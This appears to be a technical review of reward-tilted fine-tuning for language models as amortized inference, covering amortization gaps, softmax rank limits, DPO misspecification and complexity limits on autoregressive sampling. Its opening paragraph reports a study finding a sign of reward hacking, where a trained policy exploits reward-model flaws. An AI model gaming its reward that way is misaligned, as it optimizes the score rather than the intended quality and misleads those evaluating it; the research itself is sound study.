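In *BRAIN*, Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses. One version used pairs labeled by people, and the other used the starting model's own responses, ranked by a reward model. On a dialogue task, the same reward model scored the second version's responses above the dataset's preferred responses 87% of the time, against 55% for the first version. An independent language model preferred each version's responses to the dataset's about 67% of the time. Pandey and colleagues interpret this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward. Moving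 the policy closer to the reward-tilted optimum would not correct this problem and could make it worse.

### Fine-tuning described as amortized inference

Several research groups have described the fine-tuning of language models as amortized inference. The fullest account is by Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. They consider a question X, an answer Y and a chain of reasoning Z that leads from one to the other. Under a pretrained model p_LM, the posterior over chains is

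p_LM(Z|X,Y) ∝ p_LM(Z|X) p_LM(Y|X,Z).

The posterior over chains has the form of a tilted target, with p_LM(Z|X) as the reference model and the probability of the answer given the chain in place of exp(r/β). Enumerating all chains is impossible, so Hu and colleagues train a policy to sample from the posterior. They use the objective of generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which penalizes any mismatch between the probability of a text under the policy and a specified unnormalized weight. They note that the loss can reach zero on all texts at once "given enough model capacity". This condition rules out both the approximation gap and the amortization gap.

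As in the interpolation problem, the policy's input has to determine the posterior. In question answering, each question X has one correct answer, so X determines the posterior and the policy receives X alone. In a story-completion task, the same beginning can lead to many endings, so the policy receives both the beginning and the ending before it writes the missing sentence. Without the ending, no network of any size could output the right posterior for every story.

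Two of their experiments show how little we can learn about sharing from ordinary results. In one, a model with 6 billion parameters was trained to produce random integers with equal probability, which reduced the KL divergence from 3.37 to about 0.0001 nats. With only one prompt there was no amortization gap, so the result shows that the approximation and optimization gaps were tiny for a very simple target.

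In the other, the same model learned to do arithmetic with a calculator from 50 worked examples and 1,000 questions with answers, all with three or four numbers. It solved 95% of new problems with three numbers, 75% with four and 41% with five. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reward-maximizing algorithm, reached 31%, 14% and 6%. One set of weights handled all the problems, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the errors came from sharing, incomplete training, poor generalization or the target. Hu and colleagues trained for each task separately and left training a "universal reasoner" shared across tasks for future work.

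Pandey and colleagues call their method Bayesian Reward-conditioned Amortized Inference (BRAIn). They take a fine-tuned model as the prior and condition it on a response being good. They show that this posterior equals the tilted target of KL-regularized training under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn reward differences into preference probabilities. BRAIn draws 32 responses per prompt and weights them by their relative probability under the posterior. It then raises a response's probability if the policy gives it too little and lowers it if the policy gives it too much.

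They prove that the resulting loss, a modified forward KL, reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals the posterior, so the theorem identifies the optimum when the policy can reach it. Their algorithm updates one network on the summed losses of several prompts, and the theorem doesn't establish where this sum is smallest if no weights can match every posterior. The location of that minimum would also depend on the divergence. In the two-prompt example, minimizing the forward KL makes the shared policy average the target probabilities and answer A 57.5% of the time, while minimizing the reverse KL gives 62.2%.

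Pandey and colleagues also plot reward against KL divergence from the starting model. At equal divergence, BRAIn gets a higher reward than DPO trained on the same reward model. For any fixed β, a policy with higher reward at the same KL has a higher J and is therefore closer to the tilted target in reverse KL. However, the plot doesn't show how much of the remaining distance comes from sharing one policy across prompts.

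Other papers also describe reinforcement learning in general as amortized inference. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) describe training on the policy's own samples as amortized variational inference with the reverse KL. They warn that the policy can stop exploring and get stuck in a suboptimal solution, which is an optimization gap. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) emphasize a benefit of amortization: fine-tuning does the computation for inference during training instead of for every input.

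Jermyn had already noted in the post *Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning* (2022) that fine-tuning with a KL penalty approximates a Bayesian update only if training converges to the optimal distribution, which for some conditions would take an unrealistic number of samples. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also describes the procedure as approaching variational inference as it converges. Convergence removes the optimization gap, but training can converge to the best shared weights and still match no prompt's target distribution, as in the two-prompt example.

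Hu and colleagues, Pandey and colleagues, and Jermyn do not give a separate term for the gap caused by sharing one policy across prompts. The definition by Marino and colleagues for continuous actions is still the closest precedent, but it includes training error.

Part of the reason is that the standard proofs work with one distribution at a time. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states that the best parametric policy equals the exact posterior, because a KL divergence is smallest at zero. This holds only if some setting of the weights produces the posterior. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives its results for a single prompt because all its objectives decompose over prompts. This loses nothing when the policy is unrestricted. With shared weights, the objective is still an average over prompts, but it can no longer be solved separately for each prompt. In the example,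 the two prompts have separate solutions at s = 2 and s = −1, and the shared solution at s = 0.5 matches neither.

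## Which tilted targets a shared network can represent

A transformer has billions of weights instead of a single logit, but it too can match every tilted target only if one setting of the weights produces them all. For a simple class of policies, we can calculate exactly when such a setting exists.

### Log-linear policies

The class multiplies the reference model by an exponential of shared features:

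π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(θ·φ(x,y)) / Z_θ(x).

Here φ(x,y) is a fixed list of d numbers, called features, that describe the response y to the prompt x. They might record its length, its politeness or whether its final answer is correct. θ is a list of d weights, θ·φ is the weighted sum of the features, and Z_θ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) uses this class as perhaps the simplest concrete choice, and gives rewards linear in the features as a case it can handle.

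Setting π_θ equal to the tilted target and taking logarithms cancels the reference model and leaves

r(x,y)/β = θ·φ(x,y) + c(x).

The shared network can represent all the targets if and only if a single θ satisfies this equation for every prompt and every response the reference model can produce. The constant c(x) can differ freely between prompts because it cancels in the target.

If each prompt has its own θ that satisfies the equation but no θ works for all of them, the whole shortfall of the best shared policy is amortization gap. Suppose the only feature is length in hundreds of words, and each additional hundred words raises the reward by β on essay prompts and lowers it by β on factual questions. Essays need θ = 1 and factual questions need θ = −1, so no shared value works. If we add a second feature that equals length on factual questions and zero on essays, weights of 1 and −2 work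 for both. A shared policy can therefore treat prompts differently if its features distinguish them in the way the reward requires.

Such features are not always available. A prompt with three possible responses has two independent reward differences, and two weights on suitable features can match any values of those differences. Ten such prompts have 20 differences, which the same two weights can match only if the rewards happen to follow the pattern of the features.

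### The best shared policy as a regression

When no θ satisfies the equation, the best shared policy is a compromise, and calculus shows what kind. For any fixed function f of the response, the derivative of its average E_π f with respect to θ is the covariance Cov_π(φ, f). The objective for one prompt is the average of r − β log(π_θ/π_ref), and the log-ratio equals θ·φ − log Z_θ(x). The log-ratio also changes with θ, but this adds nothing to the derivative, because the average derivative of a log-probability is zero. The term log Z_θ(x) is the same for all responses and drops out of the covariance. At the optimum, therefore,

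E_x Cov_π(φ, r − βθ·φ) = 0.

Ordinary least squares leads to the same equation. The vector βθ contains the coefficients from regressing the reward on the shared features, with a separate intercept for each prompt and responses sampled from the policy itself. The residual, r − βθ·φ, is the part of the reward that the features don't explain. It is uncorrelated with the features on average over prompts, but it can be strongly correlated with them on any single prompt. In the two-prompt example, the coefficient is 0.5β. The residual is 1.5β higher for A on the first prompt and 1.5β higher for B on the second, so the two errors cancel.

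Unlike an ordinary regression, this one uses data that depend on its solution, because changing θ changes the policy and therefore the responses in the sample. The equation can have several solutions, and some of them may not be the best shared policy. Errors in fitting the reward matter only on responses that the policy produces. If the policy nearly always gives the same response to a prompt, the prompt's features barely vary, so it has little influence on the coefficients.

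The features of a real network change as it trains, but near the reference model's weights θ₀ they are almost fixed. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, use the approximation

log π_θ(y|x) ≈ log π_ref(y|x) + (θ − θ₀)·∇log π_ref(y|x),

in which the gradient of the log-probability supplies one feature per weight. When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference model, and the optimal change in the weights is the regression above divided by β, with samples from the reference model. At smaller β, the policy moves further, and this approximation becomes less reliable.

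### The rank limit of the final layer

The design of a transformer's final layer limits which distributions the model can represent, whatever its weights. The earlier layers turn each context (the prompt and the response so far) into a vector h of d numbers. The final layer stores a vector w of the same length for every token, and the token's logit is the dot product of h and w. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and rescales the results into probabilities.

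The log-probabilities form a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all its rows. The logits have rank at most d, and rescaling adds at most one. Yang, Dai and colleagues proved in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) that if the true table has a rank above d + 1, no setting of the weights gets the distribution right in every context. At the time, d was usually in the hundreds, while the true rank could be as high as the vocabulary size, around 100,000. Averaging several softmax distributions removes the limit. Their model, which does this, had slightly fewer parameters than a strong standard model and lowered test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on a small benchmark from 57.3 to 54.4.

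A reward tilt can raise the rank of the table of logits. For one-token responses, the tilted target's table is the reference model's table plus r/β, up to a constant in each row. The reference model and the policy each contribute at most d to the rank of their difference, and the row constants contribute at most one, so the policy cannot represent every target if the table of rewards has rank above 2d + 1. For longer responses, r/β is replaced by the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions, which can also be hard to compute.

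Exact-match rewards can exceed this limit. If there are 50,000 prompts and 50,000 one-token answers, and each prompt has a different correct answer worth a reward of 1, the reward table has rank 50,000. A network with d = 4,000 can represent the tilted targets only if that rank is at most 8,001.

The gap can be small even when the targets exceed the rank limit. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that whenever d is at least 2, the network can still identify the most likely token and match its probability as closely as desired. Suppose that in the example the reference model is uniform and β is about 0.065, so each target gives the correct answer 99% of the time. With d = 2, the network can place the 50,000 token vectors around a circle and point each h at the correct answer. The policy then gives the correct answer 99% and puts nearly all the rest on the two neighboring tokens, while the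 target spreads the rest over all 49,999 other tokens. The reverse KL is only about 0.10 nats, compared with 4.6 for the reference model. However, this arrangement requires logits in the hundreds of millions, too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to separate neighboring tokens, and a trained network would be unlikely to find it.

Earlier work also found the limit to be mild in practice. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) finds that some tokens can be impossible to rank first in any context, but that this is rare. *Lost in Backpropagation* concludes that expressive power alone cannot explain the bottleneck and examines its effect on training. Any loss from that effect would belong to the optimization gap.

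### Rank over whole responses

The softmax bottleneck concerns one token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, extended the table to longer texts. Each row is a history, such as a prompt, and each column pairs a continuation with a token that could follow it. They built tables from up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations, usually keeping the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation.

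The tables were approximately low rank across a wide range of models. Golowich and colleagues measured this with singular values, which measure how much each successive pattern contributes to a table. For OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the i-th value fell roughly as i^(−0.536), slightly faster than the threshold rate of i^(−1/2). When the values fall faster than this threshold, a fixed number of patterns achieves any chosen accuracy, however large the table grows, but when they fall more slowly, high accuracy requires a number of patterns that grows in proportion to the table.

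This structure can be used to generate text. Golowich and colleagues expressed a prompt as a weighted combination of unrelated, nonsensical prompts, then combined the model's outputs on those prompts to continue the original one. The continuations showed clear signs of information from the original prompt, even though the model did not receive it during generation. The combined next-token distributions were also closer to the model's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint were.

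The low rank comes from training rather than from a limit of the architecture. It does not follow from the single-token bottleneck, and an untrained OLMo-1b had an exponent of only 0.374. The structure appeared early in pretraining. These results show that reinforcement learning starts from a model with much simpler structure than the architecture allows, but they don't prove that a transformer can't represent a high-rank target.

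The approximation is also loose. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, found that the average error for OLMo2-1b fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1 for ranks between 5 and 500. On that trend, halving the error requires about 1,000 times the rank. They also note that models of exact rank 2 can express problems believed to be intractable to learn from samples, so a low-rank target isn't necessarily easy to learn.

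How much a tilt raises the rank depends on the reward. Suppose a reward scores k general qualities, such as politeness and brevity, and weights them differently for each prompt. The table of its values over prompts and complete responses has rank at most k, so the tilt adds at most k + 1 to the rank of the reference model's table. A checker that accepts a different answer for every prompt can add as much rank as there are prompts. Reducing β enlarges every entry of r/β without changing its rank, so an approximation with the same relative error misses the target's log-probabilities by more.

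### Universal approximation and networks of fixed size

Neural networks are universal approximators, meaning that for any target in a broad class and any desired accuracy, some network approximates the target that closely. This does not guarantee that a shared policy can match every tilted target, because the size of the required network depends on the target and the accuracy, while training starts with a network of fixed size. The rank limit in the theorem of Yang and colleagues holds even if the layers before the final one are a universal approximator.

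The number of possible weight settings also limits which targets a shared network can represent. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings. Suppose that each prompt has two answers and either one can have the higher reward, in any pattern across prompts. N prompts then allow 2^N patterns. With more than 128 billion prompts, there are more patterns than settings, so for some patterns no setting favors the higher-reward answer on every prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token prompts.

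The argument applies to arbitrary rewards. Useful rewards are much more regular, because similar prompts usually call for similar answers, and a network can exploit that regularity. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a particular network can represent the targets of a particular reward.

### Realizability in preference learning

Much of the theory of learning from human preferences assumes that the policy class contains the tilted target. DPO needs this assumption in its derivation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Writing each reward in terms of the tilted target makes β log Z(x) cancel:

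r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log[π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)].

DPO replaces π* with π_θ and adjusts the weights to make the observed preferences as likely as possible. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The substitution is exact only if some setting of the weights produces π* on every prompt.

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assume in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that the policy class contains the tilted target for every bounded reward. They call this assumption standard and note that even deriving the DPO loss requires it. By the counting argument above, no network of fixed size can satisfy it for a large enough set of prompts. The error bound they quote for DPO grows with the logarithm of the number of policies in the class, so enlarging the class makes the assumption more plausible but weakens the guarantee.

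Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, drops the Bradley–Terry model and allows an unknown relationship between reward differences and preferences. The method still assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy, so dropping Bradley–Terry does not reduce what the network must be able to represent. Under that assumption, the optimal policy's log-ratio to the reference model determines the reward up to an overall scale and a constant for each prompt. This is the log-linear condition again, with the log-ratio in place of θ·φ.

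In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare DPO with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the assumption fails. RLHF first fits a reward model to the preferences, then optimizes a policy against it. The comparison assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization for both methods, to isolate the effect of the model classes.

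If the policy class is misspecified but the reward model can represent the true reward, RLHF finds the best policy in the class, while DPO can find a worse one. Collecting new preference pairs during training does not always fix this, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring DPO's objective closer to RLHF's. If only the reward model is misspecified, DPO has the advantage because it doesn't use a reward model. If both are misspecified, neither method is always better.

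RLHF's best policy still has the approximation and amortization gaps. In the three-way split, any further shortfall from DPO counts toward the optimization gap, even when training has minimized the DPO loss perfectly, because the minimum of that loss is at different weights from those of RLHF's best policy.

### How DPO can reverse a preference

Gopalan and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. Every policy π_θ has an implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), for which it would be the tilted target. A reward function can be treated as a point with one coordinate for each prompt–response pair. As θ varies, the implicit rewards trace out a surface with at most as many dimensions as the network has weights, far fewer than the number of coordinates. DPO finds the point on this surface whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, measured by a KL divergence for each pair of responses,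 weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. Changing these frequencies moves the solution if the true reward lies off the surface, but not if it lies on it.

Their example has one prompt and three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The policy has one parameter and assigns probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the probability of response 1 lowers that of response 2. The data contain five comparisons of responses 1 and 2, five of responses 2 and 3, and 50 of responses 1 and 3. Their published results correspond to β = 1.

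Each pair of responses fits best at a different value of θ. People prefer response 1 to response 3 by a reward difference of 1, which the policy matches at θ = 1. The comparison of responses 1 and 2 fits best at θ = −0.5, and that of responses 2 and 3 at θ = −2. DPO settles at θ = 0.40 because the data contain so many comparisons of responses 1 and 3.

| Policy | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Average reward | J at β = 1 |
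|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| DPO, counts 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 | 0.84 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Best policy in the class | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| Tilted target | – | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 1.58 | 1.31 |

With the unequal counts, the best response becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls below the reference model's. With equal counts, DPO makes the best response the most likely and raises the average reward. The calculation uses the exact preference probabilities and the exact minimum of the loss, so the failure does not come from noise or too little data. Poor coverage is not the cause either, since the reference model gives every response the same probability.

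RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the average reward in this way. The reference model belongs to the class and has no KL penalty, so its J equals its average reward. The best policy in the class has a J at least as high, and its average reward exceeds its J by its KL penalty.

This example has only one prompt, so it has no amortization gap. The best policy in the class falls 0.15 short of the target, all of it approximation gap, and the DPO policy falls another 0.31 short. DPO is also sensitive to how many comparisons each prompt has. In the earlier two-prompt example with β = 1, suppose the data contain nine comparisons on the second prompt for every one on the first. The DPO policy then answers A about 33% of the time on both prompts. If users send the two prompts equally often, its average reverse KL is 0.42 nats, worse than the reference model's 0.28. Reinforcement learning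 on the same nine-to-one mix would give nearly the same policy, so the higher KL here comes from the mix of prompts, not the DPO loss.

### Adding the missing directions

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which follows from the regression. Near the reference model, the true reward splits into a part that the gradient features can explain and a residual uncorrelated with them. The residual doesn't affect the RLHF solution, but DPO is also trained to fit it, which distorts the weights. AuxDPO adds an adjustable number for each response in the training data to absorb the residual. A penalty keeps these numbers nearly uncorrelated with the features, so that they can't absorb the part of the reward that the policy should learn.

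In the three-response example, AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.50 and an average reward of 1.199 with the same unequal counts. The regression gives exactly this θ with samples from the reference model, because the feature's covariance with the reward is −1/3 and its variance is 2/3. The best policy in the class has θ = −1.00 because its regression uses the policy's own samples. AuxDPO achieves about 78% of the possible gain in J. Its guarantee applies only when β is large enough for the local approximation to hold.

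Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on three real models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In all 12 comparisons, which varied the model, benchmark and training data, AuxDPO was better than DPO at scoring the preferred response above the rejected one. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested its written answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. Memory use also rose, from about 29 to 82 GiB on most of the GPUs.

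These gains are consistent with misspecification but do not establish it as the cause, since the extra numbers could also absorb labeling errors or act as regularization. A more specific test trained only part of the network, which shrinks the surface of implicit rewards. AuxDPO had a clear advantage over DPO when only the last block, or a small set of added weights within it, could change. The theory predicts serious misspecification in these cases, but AuxDPO also often beat DPO when more of the network was trained.

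### The cost of a small misfit

A target can be unrealizable and still be close to a policy in the class. Suppose that some θ makes βθ·φ(x,y), plus a constant for each prompt, match the reward to within ζ for every prompt and response. The policy with those weights is the exact tilted target of a slightly wrong reward. A standard inequality for bounded variables, Hoeffding's lemma, then gives

shortfall in J ≤ ζ²/(2β).

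The best shared policy does at least as well, so the approximation and amortization gaps together can't exceed this amount. In the two-prompt example, ζ is 0.75β at s = 0.5, so the bound is 0.281β. The actual shortfall is 0.246β. For fixed ζ, the bound grows as β shrinks, because a stronger tilt magnifies errors in the reward. The shortfall is also at most 2ζ at any β, because replacing one reward with the other changes every policy's J by at most ζ.

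*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for an algorithm that learns the reward as it goes. The result bounds regret, the total shortfall in J over T rounds. If the reward class contains the true reward and is simple enough, regret grows only logarithmically with T. If the best reward in the class is wrong by up to ζ, the bound gains a term proportional to Tζ²/β, which allows a shortfall of order ζ²/β per round however long training continues. For tasks with H successive decisions, the extra term is proportional to H³Tζ²/β, so the guarantee weakens quickly as tasks get longer.

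The misspecification in these bounds is in the reward class. At each step, the algorithm tilts the reference model by its current reward estimate and samples exactly from the resulting distribution, so no policy network has to approximate it. The bounds carry over to a shared policy only if it can represent the tilt for every reward in the class, as a log-linear policy can for rewards that are linear in its features.

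The main theorems also take ζ as known, although Hong and colleagues explain how to search over candidate values with some overhead. A stronger restriction is that ζ is the largest error over all prompts and responses. For a language model, one strange text with a badly wrong reward can make ζ large, even if the policy would almost never write it. The regression condition instead weights errors by how often the policy produces each response. Hong and colleagues leave bounds based on such an average to future work.

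## Targets that are easy to score but hard to generate

A shared network can also miss a target because it cannot compute the target's probabilities quickly enough. A reward function scores a finished response, but a language model must choose each token before the rest is written. For some rewards, choosing the first token correctly requires solving a much harder problem than checking the finished answer.

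### The next-token form of the target

Write y_≤t for the first t tokens of a response and y_<t for the tokens before the t-th. Define

V(x, y_≤t) = E_ref[ exp(r(x,y)/β) | x, y_≤t ],

the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the reference model could complete those t tokens. Before the first token, V equals Z(x). Under the tilted target, the responses that begin with y_≤t have a total probability of π_ref(y_≤t|x) V(x, y_≤t) / Z(x). Dividing this by the same expression for y_<t gives

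π*(y_t|x, y_<t) = π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t) V(x, y_≤t) / V(x, y_<t).

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so each token's target probability is proportional to its reference probability times the expected value of exp(r/β) after that token.

Suppose the reference model starts a proof by induction 90% of the time and by contradiction 10% of the time. It correctly finishes 10% of its induction proofs and 90% of its contradiction proofs, and a correct proof earns a reward of 1. As β goes to zero, V becomes proportional to the chance of finishing correctly, so the target gives each opening a probability of 50%. At β of about 0.45, it gives contradiction a probability of 34%. The target's probabilities for the opening therefore depend on proofs the model has not yet written.

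Computing V exactly means summing over every continuation. With 100 tokens left and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 of them. Even a condition on a single word can require such a sum. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text ends in the word "love", which depends on every sequence that could lead up to it. Sampling can estimate V, but if only one continuation in a million earns the reward, a reliable estimate takes millions of samples for each candidate token.

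### An exact correspondence, and its cost

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that scores for whole responses and scores for next tokens can describe exactly the same distributions. An energy-based model gives each complete response y to a prompt x a score R(x,y) and a probability proportional to exp(R). The tilted target is an energy-based model with R = log π_ref + r/β. An autoregressive model scores each possible next token and applies a softmax to turn those scores into probabilities.

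To convert the first kind of model into the second, split R into a contribution ρ(s,a) from each token a, where s is the context before it. A reward for the whole response can go entirely to the last token. The next-token score is then

q(s,a) = ρ(s,a) + log Σ_a′ exp q(s+a, a′),

where s+a is the context with a appended. For the token that ends the response, q is simply ρ. Each q depends on the scores one step later, so the calculation runs backwards from the ends of all possible responses. For the tilted target, it gives q(s,a) = log π_ref(a|s) + log V(s+a), which is the formula above in logarithms. Reinforcement learning researchers know this recursion as the soft Bellman equation.

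The conversion is a bijection because every ρ gives exactly one q, and subtracting the log-sum recovers ρ from q. For a vocabulary of N tokens and responses of up to T tokens, Blondel and colleagues report that converting next-token scores to response scores takes computation of order NT, while the reverse takes order N^T. Reinforcement learning requires the second, much larger computation, because it starts from a reward and has to produce a next-token model.

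They also bound the effect of errors in q. If a network's scores are within ε of the exact ones for every context and token, then

KL(π_θ‖π*) ≤ 2Tε.

An error of at most ε in the scores changes the log-probability of any token by at most 2ε, so the log-probability of a response with at most T tokens changes by at most 2Tε. For 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, this bound is 20 nats. Hoeffding's lemma gives Tε²/2 instead, which is 0.05 nats here. Small errors in every score are therefore harmless, but they are hard to achieve because ε is the largest error over all contexts.

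Blondel and colleagues cite a universal approximation theorem under which a large enough transformer can achieve any desired approximation error ε, although its internal vectors have to grow with the vocabulary. Their experiments used vocabularies and texts small enough to compute every sum exactly. An energy-based model and an autoregressive model trained on the same data reached the same minimum loss, with similar loss curves throughout, which confirms the correspondence at this scale. They acknowledge that q has to represent both the immediate score and the value of all possible futures, but they don't compare how hard R and q are to learn, leaving that to future work.

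### Scores that no compact model can match

Complexity theory shows that q can be far harder to compute than R. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The assignment 1101 (true, true, false, true) satisfies the formula "(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)". Checking an assignment is quick, but no known method finds a satisfying assignment in polynomial time for every formula that has one.

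Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) apply this to language models in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. They consider texts that consist of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. A short program can score a text by checking whether the assignment satisfies the formula and, if it does, returning a weight that depends only on the text's length. An autoregressive model of the same distribution has to output the probability of the assignment's first bit as soon as the formula ends.

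Lin and colleagues turn any formula φ into a new formula φ′ with one extra variable placed first. φ′ is true if all its variables are false, or if the first variable is true and the others satisfy φ. Because φ′ always has at least one solution, the next-token probability is well defined. The first bit can be 1 only if φ has a solution, so a model that computed these probabilities quickly could quickly decide whether φ has a solution.

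The theorem holds even if the network grows with the length of the text, as long as its weights and its computation per token grow only polynomially. It also holds with unlimited training, or with weights supplied by an oracle. A problem is in P/poly if a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it given a polynomial amount of stored information for each input length. Most complexity theorists believe that P/poly does not contain all of NP. Under that assumption, no compact autoregressive model matches the distribution. No such model even gives positive probability to all the valid texts and no others, and in a further construction none gets every nonzero next-token probability right to within a constant factor.

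*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet et al., 2024) adapts the result to a reference model combined with a checker. The reference model writes a problem and a candidate solution, and the checker accepts only valid solutions. If P ≠ NP, no autoregressive model with polynomial-time next-token probabilities equals the reference model conditioned on acceptance. That conditioned distribution is the limit of the tilted targets as β goes to zero.

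In both constructions, the model writes the problem as well as the solution, so there is only one distribution and no separate prompts. The shortfall is therefore an approximation gap by the definitions used here. Lin and colleagues remark that their proof also rules out compact models that receive the formula as a prompt, where the shortfall can come from sharing one model across prompts.

### Formulas with a single solution

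Suppose every prompt is a formula with 100 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment. The reference model writes 100 random bits, whatever the formula is. The reward is 1 if the bits satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. The reference model succeeds about once in 10^30 attempts. At β = 0.01, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by e^100, or about 10^43, so the target puts nearly all its probability on the satisfying assignment and fails only about once in 20 trillion attempts.

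A small network dedicated to one formula can reproduce this target by storing the 100 bits. It gives the next stored bit its high target probability as long as the response matches the stored string, and after the first mismatch it gives each remaining bit a probability of 1/2. The approximation gap is therefore effectively zero. The optimum has J = 0.31, while a network that only guesses has J close to zero and is 30.7 nats from the target.

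A shared network has to find a satisfying assignment from the formula. Valiant and Vazirani's theorem shows that a promise of at most one solution does not make satisfiability easy. The proof takes any formula with n variables and adds random constraints to produce n + 1 new formulas. Any solution to a new formula also solves the original. If the original has a solution, with probability at least 1/4 some new formula has exactly one solution.

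Suppose a compact shared network solved every single-solution formula at least half the time. One could then test any formula by generating a list, running the network on each entry and checking its answers against the original. If a solution exists, each new list finds one with probability at least 1/8, so 50 lists all miss at most about 0.1% of the time. If no solution exists, every check fails. A standard argument replaces the random choices with a polynomial amount of stored information, which would put NP inside P/poly. The same reasoning rules out a much lower success rate, such as one in a million, because more repetitions compensate for the lower rate.

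This argument applies the two theorems, but neither Lin and colleagues nor Valiant and Vazirani state it themselves. It shows that a target can be easy for a network dedicated to one prompt and still be out of reach for a compact network that serves all such prompts. The rewards in the earlier counting argument were arbitrary, but here one short program computes the reward for every prompt. A simple scoring rule therefore does not guarantee a compact policy.

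The gap appears only when the tilt is strong. With 100 variables, 1/β must exceed about 69 for a sample from the target to succeed more often than it fails. At 1/β = 10, samples from the target succeed only about twice in 10^26 attempts, and the reference model already matches the target almost exactly.

The amortization gap is an average over prompts, so failures on a few rare formulas might barely affect it. A minimax argument shows that average performance can also be poor. If every mix of formulas had some compact network that did reasonably well on it, then a polynomial number of these networks, tried in turn, would solve every formula, because answers are easy to check. At arbitrarily large lengths, there must therefore be a mix of single-solution formulas on which every compact network does badly on average, though the argument does not identify it.

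Anyone can generate a mix of factoring prompts. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) uses the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ...". A program can easily write such sentences by choosing two primes and then multiplying them. A language model that receives the product has to factor it, which many researchers assume is intractable when the primes are large and random. If a reward accepts only the correct factors, smallest first, each prompt again has one right answer, which a network dedicated to that prompt could store. If the assumption holds, every compact shared network fails on nearly all sufficiently long prompts of this kind.

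Cao and Vempala's main theorem is more favorable to next-token prediction. It covers recurrent networks and tests of bounded size that examine k tokens at a time. Minimizing the next-token loss can produce a network whose output no such test can reliably distinguish from the training distribution. The network's size grows polynomially with k and does not depend on document length. However, the bound on its running time grows faster than exponentially with k, so the theorem is consistent with the hardness results. The theorem is also about imitating training text, which is a different task from reaching a reward-tilted target.

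### What hidden text and chains of thought add

A model that can write hidden text before its visible output avoids some of these limits. Lin and colleagues study autoregressive models with latent variables, which are tokens the model generates but leaves out of the final text. To sample a formula together with a solution, the model can use hidden tokens to choose an assignment, then write a formula that the assignment satisfies. They prove that compact models of this kind can produce exactly the solvable instances of any problem in NP. The hidden tokens help only when they come before the visible text.

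In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) use one-way functions to isolate the effect of generation order. Such a function f is easy to compute but hard to invert on a random input. Their example text is f(X) followed by X, where X is a random n-bit string. A program can sample X first, compute f(X) and print both. A compact left-to-right sampler without hidden memory has to write f(X) first and then find a matching X, which requires inverting f. They prove that the forward KL from the true distribution to any such sampler's output exceeds log₂ n bits for large n.

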